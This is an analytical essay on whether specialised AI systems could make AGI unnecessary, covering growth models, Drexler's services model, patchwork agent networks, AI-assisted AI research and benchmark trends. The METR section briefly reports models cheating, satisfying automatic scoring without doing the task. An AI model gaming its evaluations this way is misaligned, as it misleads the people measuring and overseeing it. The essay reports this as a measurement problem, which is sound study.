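Sytsma calls Agent World's lead unsurprising, because he defines Tool World as an economy held back by the growth of the human population. His equations put Tool World at a further disadvantage by assuming that AI tools help only researchers. A nurse or an accountant who uses AI produces no more than before, except through the general technology that research eventually yields. Yet he cites estimates that AI tools raise productivity by 14% to 60% across a range of occupations. If tools made every worker 30% more productive, output in the Tool World equation would rise by about 19% (1.3^0.65 = 1.19) even without extra investment, compared with the 3% that his model attributes to tools after twenty years.

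Sytsma makes optimistic assumptions about Agent World because he wants an upper limit on what agents could add. He assumes that agents are perfect substitutes for people, that they are safe and do what people intend, and that the economy adjusts to them without mass unemployment or political backlash. He does not explicitly model limits on electricity. If people and agents instead complemented each other, as he says studies of current AI suggest, the supply of people would still limit growth. The results depend most on how many agents a unit of computing can run. Sytsma calls this number highly uncertain and varies it a thousandfold.

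The larger problem for judging narrow AI is that the two worlds differ in both breadth and autonomy, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of systems that are narrow but work without a person, such as self-driving cars. An economy with millions of narrow agents would escape some of Tool World's limits, because driverless lorries and automated laboratories would add to the workforce just as general agents do. Sytsma's figure of 3.6 comes from comparing unlimited artificial workers with AI research assistants. It can't be used to estimate what AGI would add to an economy that already had excellent specialised systems, including autonomous ones.

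Sytsma also calculates that Tool World's other advantages, such as safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's 2025 output to make up for its slower growth until 2045. The exact figure depends on how much a planner dislikes risk. He considers this a fairly low threshold if AGI could cause a catastrophe, but the cost of going without agents could grow considerably after 2045. A cautious society might therefore reasonably forgo AGI because of the danger, even if specialised systems left a great deal of valuable work for AGI to do.

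### Why the last tasks can be worth so much

Economists who divide the economy into tasks can model partial automation more directly. Their results depend on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) sets σ below 1, so the tasks AI has not automated still limit economic output even when the automated ones become vastly more productive.

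For example, suppose specialised systems take over 90% of tasks and do a hundred times as much of each, while people do the other 10% at the old rate. Output starts at 1, and every task starts out equally important.

| σ | Total output | Share of spending on the remaining 10% of tasks | Further gain if AGI multiplies those tasks by 100 too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 92% | 10.9 times |
| 1 | 63 | 10% | 1.6 times |
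| 2 | 83 | 1% | 1.2 times |

When σ is 0.5, narrow AI's success with 90% of the tasks makes the rest more valuable, because they now limit total output. A laboratory that can design a million drugs a day but test only ten would pay a lot for faster testing and almost nothing for more designs. When σ is 2, customers buy more of what has become cheap, and AGI adds little. Whether specialised systems leave little valuable work therefore depends on σ as well as on how many tasks they can do.

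*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses the economist Pascual Restrepo's definition of such bottlenecks. A task is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in total output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that task done or the value of doing a little more of it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) summarises a related finding by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti that automation can lead to explosive growth only if it removes every weak link in production.

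These models differ on whether bottlenecks would limit growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), in its review of research, reports that Philippe Aghion and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the sectors hardest to improve would limit growth even if AI generated ideas. It also describes a 2026 model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

Bottlenecks matter less if people can move to the remaining work. Suppose, in the example with σ at 0.5, that everyone whose job disappeared could do the last 10% of tasks as well as the people already doing them. Ten times as many people would then do that work, output would rise from 9.2 to about 53, and AGI could multiply it by only a further 1.9. In practice, retraining is slow and some people could not do the remaining jobs at all, so the gain from moving people would be smaller.

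Substitution may also become easier over time as companies reorganise around whatever has become cheap. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, represents the relationship between human and AI labour with a single fixed number, but its developers acknowledge that the real relationship is likely to be more complex and to change.

Demand for AGI also depends on whether AGI could do the work that narrow AI leaves. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* treats physical tasks as the lasting bottlenecks, and an AGI without a capable body could not repair a roof. GATE's developers mention rules that could reserve some work for human lawyers or judges. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* identifies checking as the final weak link and argues that even if AI did 99% of the work, the 1% that is essential human oversight would hold back growth. In all these cases, the valuable work left undone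 by specialised systems would create demand for robots, changes in the law or trustworthy inspectors, but not much demand for AGI.

AGI would be more useful if the remaining tasks were intellectual, such as choosing which experiment to run or noticing that two specialised systems had contradicted each other. New tasks would also make AGI more useful, because they will usually have no specialised system yet. *Bridging Distant Ideas* notes that technology creates tasks in which people still have an advantage.

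### Motives other than profit

Governments may want AGI even if companies do not need it. Aguirre says that nations publicly cite economic and scientific leadership, but privately see AGI as a possible military revolution comparable to nuclear weapons. If so, a government satisfied with specialised systems for civilian life could still fund AGI to avoid falling behind a rival. Sytsma leaves rivalry between countries out of his model, but notes that if one country adopted agents and another did not, the difference in growth could shift global power.

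Narrow AI could meet some military demand. Gwern describes how the United States Air Force struggled to recruit and keep enough people to oversee its drones, which put pressure on it to let the drones act with less supervision. But a drone needs only to fly, find a target and perhaps fire, so a narrow system with more autonomy would be enough. The military case for AGI is stronger for planning a campaign, inventing weapons or responding to new kinds of attack.

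People can also fund projects for prestige, even when there are few customers. The United States landed people on the Moon in 1969 with almost no commercial demand. It stopped in 1972, which resembles the prediction that people will prove AGI possible and then lose interest. But unlike a Moon landing, a finished AGI could keep working, so losing interest after the first success might come too late to matter much.

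Scientific curiosity alone is probably a weaker motive. *llms as a planning overhang* predicts that researchers will build agents whatever the risks, because they love making things. That may well be true of many researchers, but building the most capable systems currently takes expensive computing that somebody has to pay for.

According to Aguirre, DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all founded to develop AGI. He adds that the people racing to build it tend to believe that intelligence brings power and that they would use that power best. A laboratory with such a mission has a reason to spend its profits from specialised systems on AGI, so narrow AI could help fund AGI instead of replacing the demand for it. But companies do change their missions, and investors could insist on a change if AGI research kept losing money while specialised products did well.

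Average demand is a poor guide to whether anyone will build AGI. Suppose that 99 of 100 governments and companies would pay nothing for it, and the last would pay $200 billion. The average is only $2 billion, but if AGI costs $100 billion, the last one could build it alone. Expected profit could be enough to motivate such a builder. Sytsma estimates that bringing takeoff forward by one month would be worth about $1.4 trillion in an economy the size of America's in 2025. That figure depends on all his optimistic assumptions about agents, but a company that captured even 1% of that value would gain $14 billion for each month it saved.

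Cost also limits who can act on these motives. If AGI costs a trillion dollars, only a few governments and very large companies could pay for it, and they might be able to agree not to build it. If the cost later falls to a billion, a single rich enthusiast could pay for it even if no one else wanted it.

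## Does narrow progress hold back general AI or bring it closer?

Good specialised systems would delay AGI only if work on them does not also help people build AGI. That work might slow AGI down by drawing researchers and money away from more general systems. But it might also bring AGI closer, because developers could assemble a general system from specialised parts, spend the profits from specialised products on more ambitious research, or use AI that is good at programming to build better AI.

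### The narrow AI trap

Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, argue that narrow work has held AGI back for decades. They reason that when a programmer works out a solution and writes it into a program, the intelligence is the programmer's, and the program only carries out the solution. A generally intelligent system would find the solution itself and adapt when the problem changed.

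Teams that sincerely want to build a general system can fall into the "narrow AI trap." Suppose a team wants a program that can learn any board game from its rulebook, but its investors expect a demonstration of ten games in three months. The team can keep working on the learning, which may not be ready in time, or write special code for the ten games. The special code will probably make a better demonstration, but it will be useless for an eleventh game.

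Voss and Jovanović think that incentives push almost everyone towards special-purpose code. Academics need publications, companies need impressive demonstrations to raise money, and most researchers would rather beat an existing benchmark than replace it. An early AGI would probably do badly on those benchmarks, because they measure existing skills rather than the ability to learn new ones. Voss and Jovanović add that tens of thousands of people work in AI, but very few work directly on AGI.

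The trap clearly exists. When OpenAI prepared o1-ioi for the 2024 programming olympiad, its engineers designed by hand the procedure for choosing between candidate programs. But the case also suggests that a company need not stay in the trap for long. OpenAI kept working on its general models at the same time, and the next one did better without the procedure. A small team with one year of funding might never get to build that better general model.

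The claim that hardly anyone works on AGI depends on a strict way of counting. Voss and Jovanović count a project only if it is an identified step in a detailed plan for AGI, and they exclude generative AI. They thought it extremely unlikely that language models would grow into AGI, partly because these models learn almost everything before their release. Voss's company, AIGO.ai, works on a rival approach. Someone who thinks language models are a step towards AGI would count most of the leading laboratories' research. Even Voss and Jovanović expect carefully checked answers from language models to help supply the general knowledge an AGI will need, so the work they see as a diversion would still contribute to AGI.

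### Where researchers and money go

Goldfeder and colleagues criticize a different kind of concentration, the field's focus on one design. Most leading general systems are language models that produce text one piece at a time, and shared software and benchmarks encourage researchers to keep improving that design. They write that "homogeneity kills research" because progress is fastest when people explore many approaches.

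They also doubt that this design can handle long tasks. If each piece of text has a probability e of containing an error that ruins the answer, the chance that an answer of n pieces is correct is

(1 − e)^n

If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting each piece of an answer wrong, an answer of 1,000 pieces would be correct about 37% of the time, and one of 5,000 pieces less than 1% of the time. This assumes that errors are independent and never corrected, so models that check their work can do better. Goldfeder and colleagues want more work on world models, which learn a compact description of their surroundings and use it to predict what will happen next.

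If they are right, the concentration on language models could delay AGI by years. But the delay would come from a general-purpose technology crowding out its rivals, including specialised systems, and not from narrow AI.

Figures on where researchers work do not show whether narrow progress holds back general AI or brings it closer. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that nearly 70% of people with new AI doctorates took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies also built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. But companies employ people on advertising systems and fraud detection as well as on general models, and nobody seems to have a good count of how many researchers work on each.

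Some founders worry that products distract from research. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and promised to release no product before superintelligence, so that product cycles would not interfere with the research. Investors still gave the company $1 billion that year. This suggests that the distraction is real, but also that a well-known researcher can raise a lot of money without promising earlier products.

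Narrow research can also help general AI in ways nobody planned. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, in a 2017 paper that tested it mainly on translating English into German and French. The graphics chips that made modern neural networks practical came from the video game industry. In 2016, a funder who wanted to support narrow research without bringing AGI closer would have had no obvious reason to avoid translation or games.

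### Drexler's AI services model

Goldfeder and colleagues recommend building the strongest available specialist systems and, where a job needs several, deliberately engineering their coordination. Drexler's 2019 model, comprehensive AI services (CAIS), describes where such a strategy could lead. It starts from how people already make AI. Researchers pick a task, decide which designs to consider, define good performance, and search for a design that achieves it. The result is a service, a system that does a bounded task with bounded time and resources. Services can use other services, so one that designs aircraft might call on others for language understanding and engineering calculations.

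Drexler reasons that if advances in AI can gradually automate every human task, they can gradually automate the tasks in AI research and development too. When he wrote, programs could already search for better network designs and training methods, although people had to specify where to search. He expected fundamental new ideas to depend on people for some time, but thought automating just the routine experiments could greatly speed up the testing of those ideas.

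Eventually the collection would include services that develop new ones. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will miss appointments, and no existing service can do it. One service gathers the hospital's requirements, another proposes designs, and others train and test the candidates. A rival service checks for faults, and a model of human approval flags a design that uses patients' religion. After release, another service monitors the predictor and collects data for the next version. The hospital gets its predictor without any of the services having to modify itself.

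For Drexler, general intelligence means an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. A comprehensive collection of AI services is general in this sense because it can develop services it lacks. This is why his 2019 workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, say that the C in CAIS plays the same role as the G in AGI.

He gives practical reasons for keeping development separate from use. A translation program doesn't need to include the tools for building AI. A central developer of self-driving cars can learn from millions of miles of driving a day, far more than any one car experiences. Engineers can also test a stable product before they release it, which is harder if the product keeps rewriting itself.

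Drexler concludes that a single AGI agent would "offer no compelling value" to people who already had these services. But he expects such agents to become easier to build as their usefulness declines, and he warns that advanced services could help people build dangerous ones. His model therefore does not support the premise that narrow progress does not lead to AGI, because he expects narrow progress to lead directly, and perhaps quickly, to general ability.

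### Would a single system overtake the services?

Critics of the model mostly accept that services will come first. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized Drexler's report, expects this because developers can build structured systems earlier and with less computing power. But he thinks a single AGI agent would outperform the services at most tasks once someone could build one. In computer vision and language processing, systems that learned a whole task from beginning to end beat systems that engineers had divided into parts.

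In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) explains why dividing up a task can be hard. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote, and combine it with broad background knowledge. He could not see how one service would hold that understanding while another wrote the essay. The parts could exchange information in a form they had learned for themselves and people could not understand, but then the word "service" would mean very little, because each lobe of the human brain could count as one.

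Ngo also notes that people use most of the same mental faculties for most of their tasks. If many services need the same faculties, it is more efficient to put those faculties in one system, especially one that can learn new tasks quickly. He expects similar consolidation within companies. If one AI sets a company's strategy and another carries it out, a chief executive who cannot improve on either only causes delay, so the company would have a reason to join the two systems and leave the executive out.

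Drexler thinks people overestimate the efficiency of a unified agent because they can't see the complex work that still has to happen inside it. This is a fair reply to the claim that one agent would be simpler, but it doesn't address Shah's evidence that systems often perform better when they learn their own internal structure.

Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, raised a more damaging objection in a discussion of Drexler's report. He asked why someone wouldn't just connect several services together, or hire services to help design an AGI. A planning service that passes its plans to a service that carries them out already looks a lot like an agent. Shah replied that each service could still work within a fixed time and that people could inspect the plan before it was carried out. But he granted that this difference might not solve any major safety problem, and Dai could not see why connecting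 the services would be difficult. If Dai is right, a world with excellent services would be close to having AGI agents, whether or not people thought they needed them.

### What language models changed

The services model dates from just before large language models became prominent. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that the services model led readers to expect developers to train a separate model from scratch for each task, starting with the cheapest. Instead, companies train one large foundation model on broad data and then adapt it to particular jobs for a small fraction of what the original training cost.

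The essay illustrates the difference with invented figures. If automating each task costs $1 trillion, companies will automate the most profitable tasks first and reach the rest slowly. Suppose instead that general ability costs $999 billion to create and then $1 billion to adapt to each task. With a budget of $1 trillion a year, the first approach automates one task a year. The second approach also automates one task in the first year, but it can automate a thousand the next year.

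Real progress could be more gradual, because generality comes in degrees. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* acknowledges that each GPT model was more general than the last. Its guess is that going from automating a few valuable tasks to automating almost everything people do would take five to ten orders of magnitude more training computation. Still, the example shows how narrow products could spread slowly for years without giving much indication of how soon broad automation would arrive.

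The essay still predicts specialised systems, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. A translation model can drop abilities it does not need, while an AI chief executive might benefit from being as general as possible. But most specialised systems would be derived from a few foundation models, so their customers would indirectly pay for general AI. Improving these systems would often mean improving the general model underneath.

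Drexler, who made the best-known argument that AGI agents are unnecessary, accepted much of this when he returned to his model in 2023. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but language models showed that a single technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He stressed that developers still adapt these models to focused roles, and that general ability makes this easier. He also conceded that language models significantly weakened his argument about the complexity of a single general system, though not decisively. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unified agent would be more valuable than a team of focused ones, but he thought people would probably build such agents anyway, out of habit, convenience or a desire for bragging rights.

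### A patchwork of agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) have since developed a similar idea in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They suggest that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of many agents, none of which is an AGI. The agents would have different skills or tools, and each would pass on work that another could do better.

The paper's example is a report on a company's finances. One agent finds news and official filings, a second extracts figures such as revenue and net income, and a third writes code to analyse the trends. A coordinating agent assigns these jobs and combines the results into a report that none of the agents could have produced alone.

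The example is less impressive than it sounds, because one current language model that can use a search tool and run code could probably do all four jobs. Tomašev and colleagues also allow that the members may be copies of one base model. The specialists would then differ mainly in their tools and instructions, and the group's breadth would come largely from the general model they share.

The case for a patchwork of specialised agents is mainly economic. The most capable model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough, and developers supply many specialised agents and software to route requests between them. AGI would then be a "state of affairs", an economy of agents in which people mostly set directions and check results. This is plausible for work done in large volumes but harder to defend for rare tasks, where building a specialist costs more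 than it saves.

Tomašev and colleagues expect the timing to depend on how easily agents can work together. Shared standards such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent help agents find and use tools or other agents. If connecting agents stays hard, the network will remain sparse and general ability will arrive later. If it becomes almost effortless, the network could grow complex very quickly. General ability could also arrive suddenly if years of work on specialist agents leave only a better coordinating program missing, and someone then adds one to agents already in use.

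General AI that emerged from a network of many companies' agents might go unnoticed at first. A laboratory can test a single model before launch, but such a network has no launch date. Tomašev and colleagues propose monitoring whether groups of agents routinely solve problems that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. They would also track how often new collaborations produce new abilities and whether stable clusters of closely connected agents form.

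So far, there is little evidence that AGI can be assembled from purely narrow parts. Systems such as ChemCrow and Google's AI co-scientist use a general language model to choose among specialised tools. Ngo expected this because he thought that combining modules for unfamiliar tasks would require a broad understanding of the world. Narrow progress probably does not lead to AGI by itself, but general-purpose models already exist, and each good narrow system gives them another tool.

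### What assembly does to the word "unnecessary"

A collection of services that can quickly develop whatever it lacks counts as AGI, as does a router that builds its own missing specialists. The collection's owners may not need a single agent with the same abilities, which could matter a great deal for safety, but they are still using AGI.

New tasks keep appearing, so a collection of specialists must keep growing to cover nearly all valuable work. Suppose that 1,000 valuable new tasks appear each year and that ten engineers need a year to build a specialist for each. The collection then needs 10,000 engineers just to keep up, and every new task waits a year. An AGI would be useful during that wait. If the collection's owners automate the engineering so that a new specialist takes an hour to build, the wait disappears, but only because the automated collection has become an AGI. Between these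 extremes, the collection becomes more general as it needs less time and less human help to add a specialist.

AGI can therefore be unnecessary only if people keep developing the new specialists themselves, fast enough that little value is lost. It isn't enough for people to be involved in some other role. Tomašev and colleagues describe a network that sets its own objectives and hires people for narrow expert jobs or physical work. They would still call it a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, because the network makes the decisions and the people supply the skills it lacks.

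### Do today's products pay for AGI?

The companies trying to build AGI already earn a lot from products that fall short of it. OpenAI's finance chief said its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, Sherwood News reported. In September 2026, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, a figure OpenAI has not confirmed. A source told Reuters that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

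Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from the year before, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Even if both estimates above are right, OpenAI and Anthropic together earn less than a fifth of that. The comparison is rough, because the four companies also build data centres for ordinary cloud customers, and the two laboratories pay some of their revenue to the same companies for computing. But it suggests that sales of AI models do not yet cover the cost of the expansion. Bloomberg reported in September that OpenAI was seeking at least another $30 billion from investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

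Sales still help close the gap, since investors are more willing to fund a company whose revenue has more than tripled in a year. Current products therefore pay for more general models both directly, through revenue, and indirectly, by attracting loans and investment.

This is weaker evidence about narrow AI, because ChatGPT and Claude are general-purpose models. Advertising is a better example. Specialised systems choose which advertisement to show each person, and in 2024 advertising brought in about three-quarters of Alphabet's revenue and nearly all of Meta's. The profits help to pay for Google's Gemini and Meta's general models. They also supported DeepMind's research on general AI for years before chatbots earned anything, when DeepMind had few customers outside Google.

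The effect depends on who receives the profits from narrow AI. A drug company that succeeds with its own narrow models has no particular reason to spend the money on AGI. But if it adapts a model from one of the big laboratories or rents computing from Google, part of its budget goes to a company that has a reason to invest in AGI.

Products can also take chips and engineers away from research inside the same company. Chips may be used to answer customers' questions instead of training the next model, and engineers may repair a billing system instead of inventing a new training method. Rapid growth in sales could therefore slow research for a while when chips are scarce. Over several years the revenue probably matters more, because it pays for additional chips and engineers.

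### AI that works on AI

Most specialised systems do little to speed up AI research. A better weather forecast does not help anyone train a language model. But programming and chip design are also specialities, and progress in either directly helps researchers develop more general AI.

Google has used AlphaChip, a narrow system that arranges components on a chip, to help design several generations of the processors on which it trains Gemini. Outside researchers have disputed how much better AlphaChip is than existing methods. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is used for more than chip design. Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the new versions, and AlphaEvolve builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind said that a scheduling rule found this way recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Another change made an important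 calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened the training run by 1%.

These gains are small but valuable at Google's scale. AlphaEvolve works only where a computer can score the result automatically, which excludes many research decisions, such as which questions are worth asking. It is also a specialised use of a general model, so it shows the value of automating one part of research more than the power of narrow AI alone.

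Anthropic's figures for 2026 are much more dramatic. *When AI builds itself* says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The share of code is also a poor measure of how much of the work Claude does, since someone still has to decide what to build and whether the result is right, and a model can easily produce a lot of code.

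OpenAI said in *Research acceleration*, also in September, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The company means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set priorities. The claim again rests on the company's own measurements. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

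An independent test was less encouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A test of GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two cases cannot establish how often agents fail, and newer models have appeared since. But the result fits fairly well with the companies' own descriptions, in which AI also does much of the execution and people set the direction.

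### How strong the feedback is

Amdahl's law explains how AI can write most of a laboratory's code without speeding up its research much. Suppose programming takes 40% of the time in a research project, and AI makes it five times faster. The project then takes 68% of its original time, so research goes about 1.5 times as fast. Even if programming took no time, research would go only about 1.7 times as fast. To double the pace, AI has to halve the project's total time, so it must also reduce the time spent choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace.

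Faster research also produces better AI, which speeds up research again. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much of each gain carries over into the next round. Suppose an initial improvement of 10% leads to a further 4%, then another 1.6%, and so on. The gains shrink towards zero and add up to about 17%. If each round instead produced at least as much improvement as the one before, progress would keep accelerating until something else limited it, such as the supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops are still too weak to sustain themselves.

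That conclusion is a good reason to doubt that AI research is already moving beyond the control of the people directing it. It gives much weaker support to the premise that narrow progress does not lead to AGI. A feedback loop that fades still leaves research further ahead than it would have been, and even a single round of faster programming brings AGI somewhat closer.

What matters for a delay is whether narrow AI takes more from AGI research than it gives back. If specialised work draws away a share d of the people and computing that would have gone to AGI, and its tools make the rest more productive by a proportion g, the pace of AGI research becomes

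(1 − d) × (1 + g)

times what it would have been, assuming that progress is proportional to effort. If narrow work takes 20% of the resources, a productivity gain of 25% is enough to cancel the loss. A gain of 30% would leave AGI research 4% faster. And if profits from narrow products also enlarged the budget by half, it would be 56% faster, although in practice extra money usually buys less than proportional progress.

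Nobody has measured d or g well enough to put numbers into this formula. A net delay currently looks unlikely, because AI companies sell programming tools that their own researchers use, and they spend much of the income on larger models. Programming is also too useful for companies to leave out. A delay would be more plausible if the most successful specialised systems, like weather models, did nothing for AI research, and if their owners kept the profits out of general AI.

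## How hard AGI still is to build

For narrow AI to make AGI unnecessary, AGI has to stay out of reach until specialised systems and augmented people can do most of what people want AGI for. Suppose that takes 20 years. If AGI is 5 years away, someone will probably build it while most of the need is still there. If it is 30 years away, companies will have 10 years to notice that they no longer need it. Evidence that AGI will not arrive by 2030 therefore supports only a short delay, which may not be long enough.

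The argument also requires that whatever makes AGI hard leaves narrow AI largely unaffected. If no AI can learn a new job from a few examples, engineers cannot build narrow systems for rare and unfamiliar work either, because they have too little data to train them. People would have to keep doing that work, so the argument would rely more heavily on human augmentation. The argument would be stronger if the obstacle were high running costs, because these also favour narrow systems.

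### Tests that models have overtaken

Predictions that AI will fail at something have often been wrong. In 2022 LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that no language model, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes such things down. By 2023, language models were correctly answering that the object would move.

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests around tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. The third version, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player must work out what the controls do, what counts as winning, and how to win. People can solve all of the games. A system that needs many more moves than people do gets only partial credit.

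When the test was released, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September with ARC Prize's standard software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 99.9% with OpenAI's memory adapter and calls the test saturated, meaning that scores have no room left to rise. ARC Prize considers 62.7% the fair score to compare with other models, and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

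Even a genuine 100% would not establish that. The games are short and self-contained, and a player soon finds out whether a move worked, which is not true of most jobs. When o3 did well on the first version of the test in December 2024, Chollet wrote that passing it was not the same as achieving AGI. He thought AGI would have arrived once people could no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. People still could in March 2026, when models that did very well on the first version scored below 1% on the third. But the first version stayed hard for AI for about five years, while the third lost most of its difficulty in six months.

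FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, is a set of unpublished mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Its hardest section, Tier 4, has research-level problems that can take specialists weeks. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025. Epoch later corrected many errors in the benchmark, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems in the revised Tier 4. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that the model then solved the last one, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. OpenAI paid for many FrontierMath problems and has access to them, so the result is less independent than it looks. Still, in November 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao had expected that AI would be unable to solve the hardest problems in the original, easier set for several years.

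Models now also help solve open problems in mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* (2026) reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of these problems. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. If the proof holds up, it would be very hard to argue that language models can only repeat their training data.

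AI's success in mathematics is still a poor guide to how well it will do work that a computer cannot score. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, overestimated AI in 2016 when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. Ten years later, hospitals still need radiologists.

### Time horizons

A broader measure of progress comes from METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR pays specialists to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives a model six attempts at each task and fits a curve to the results. One way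 to write the curve is

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 16 hours and b is 1. The model then completes half of 16-hour tasks and 80% of 4-hour tasks, but reaches 99% only on tasks of less than ten minutes. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more very short tasks.

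The 16 hours in a 16-hour horizon is the time a person would need for the task, and a model usually finishes far sooner. The model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizons have grown very fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), which used a larger set of tasks, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

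METR released its latest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

Going from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year takes between five and six doublings of the time horizon. A model would get there in the summer of 2028 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or in early 2030 at the older rate of seven months. If the time horizon were a good measure of closeness to AGI, narrow AI would have very little time to take AGI's place.

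But the measurements are imprecise. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) stressed that its 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to more than twenty. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR warned in May that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable with its tasks at the time, which is partly why it has since added longer ones.

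Cheating adds to the uncertainty, because a model can sometimes satisfy the automatic scoring without doing the task. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. Depending on how METR treats cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours.

The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth look less impressive, but not the recent growth, because difficulty rises steadily with task length above 30 minutes.

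In *Against the METR graph* (2026), Witkin goes further and argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many workers. He objects that METR timed a small, biased sample of people, and that the tasks are unrealistic because a computer can score them all, they involve no other people or agents, and few penalize mistakes. His conclusion seems too strong, since a steady rise on the same kinds of task is some evidence. But he is right that the graph doesn't show what length of real job AI can do. METR agrees, and says that even an 8-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs.

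METR's November results support this caution. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

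### What goes wrong in real work

AI companies have begun to publish how well their agents do on their own employees' tasks. OpenAI's November update of *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete research tasks without help. Fitting METR's curve to those estimates, using the midpoint of each task-length range, gives a rough time horizon for real work.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
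|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The length of task that agents could complete 50% of the time doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tests, but the length they could complete 80% of the time hardly changed. In March, doubling a task's length halved the odds of success, but in October it cut them by only 37%. Agents had got much better at long tasks without becoming reliable at short ones, which suggests that length is no longer their main problem.

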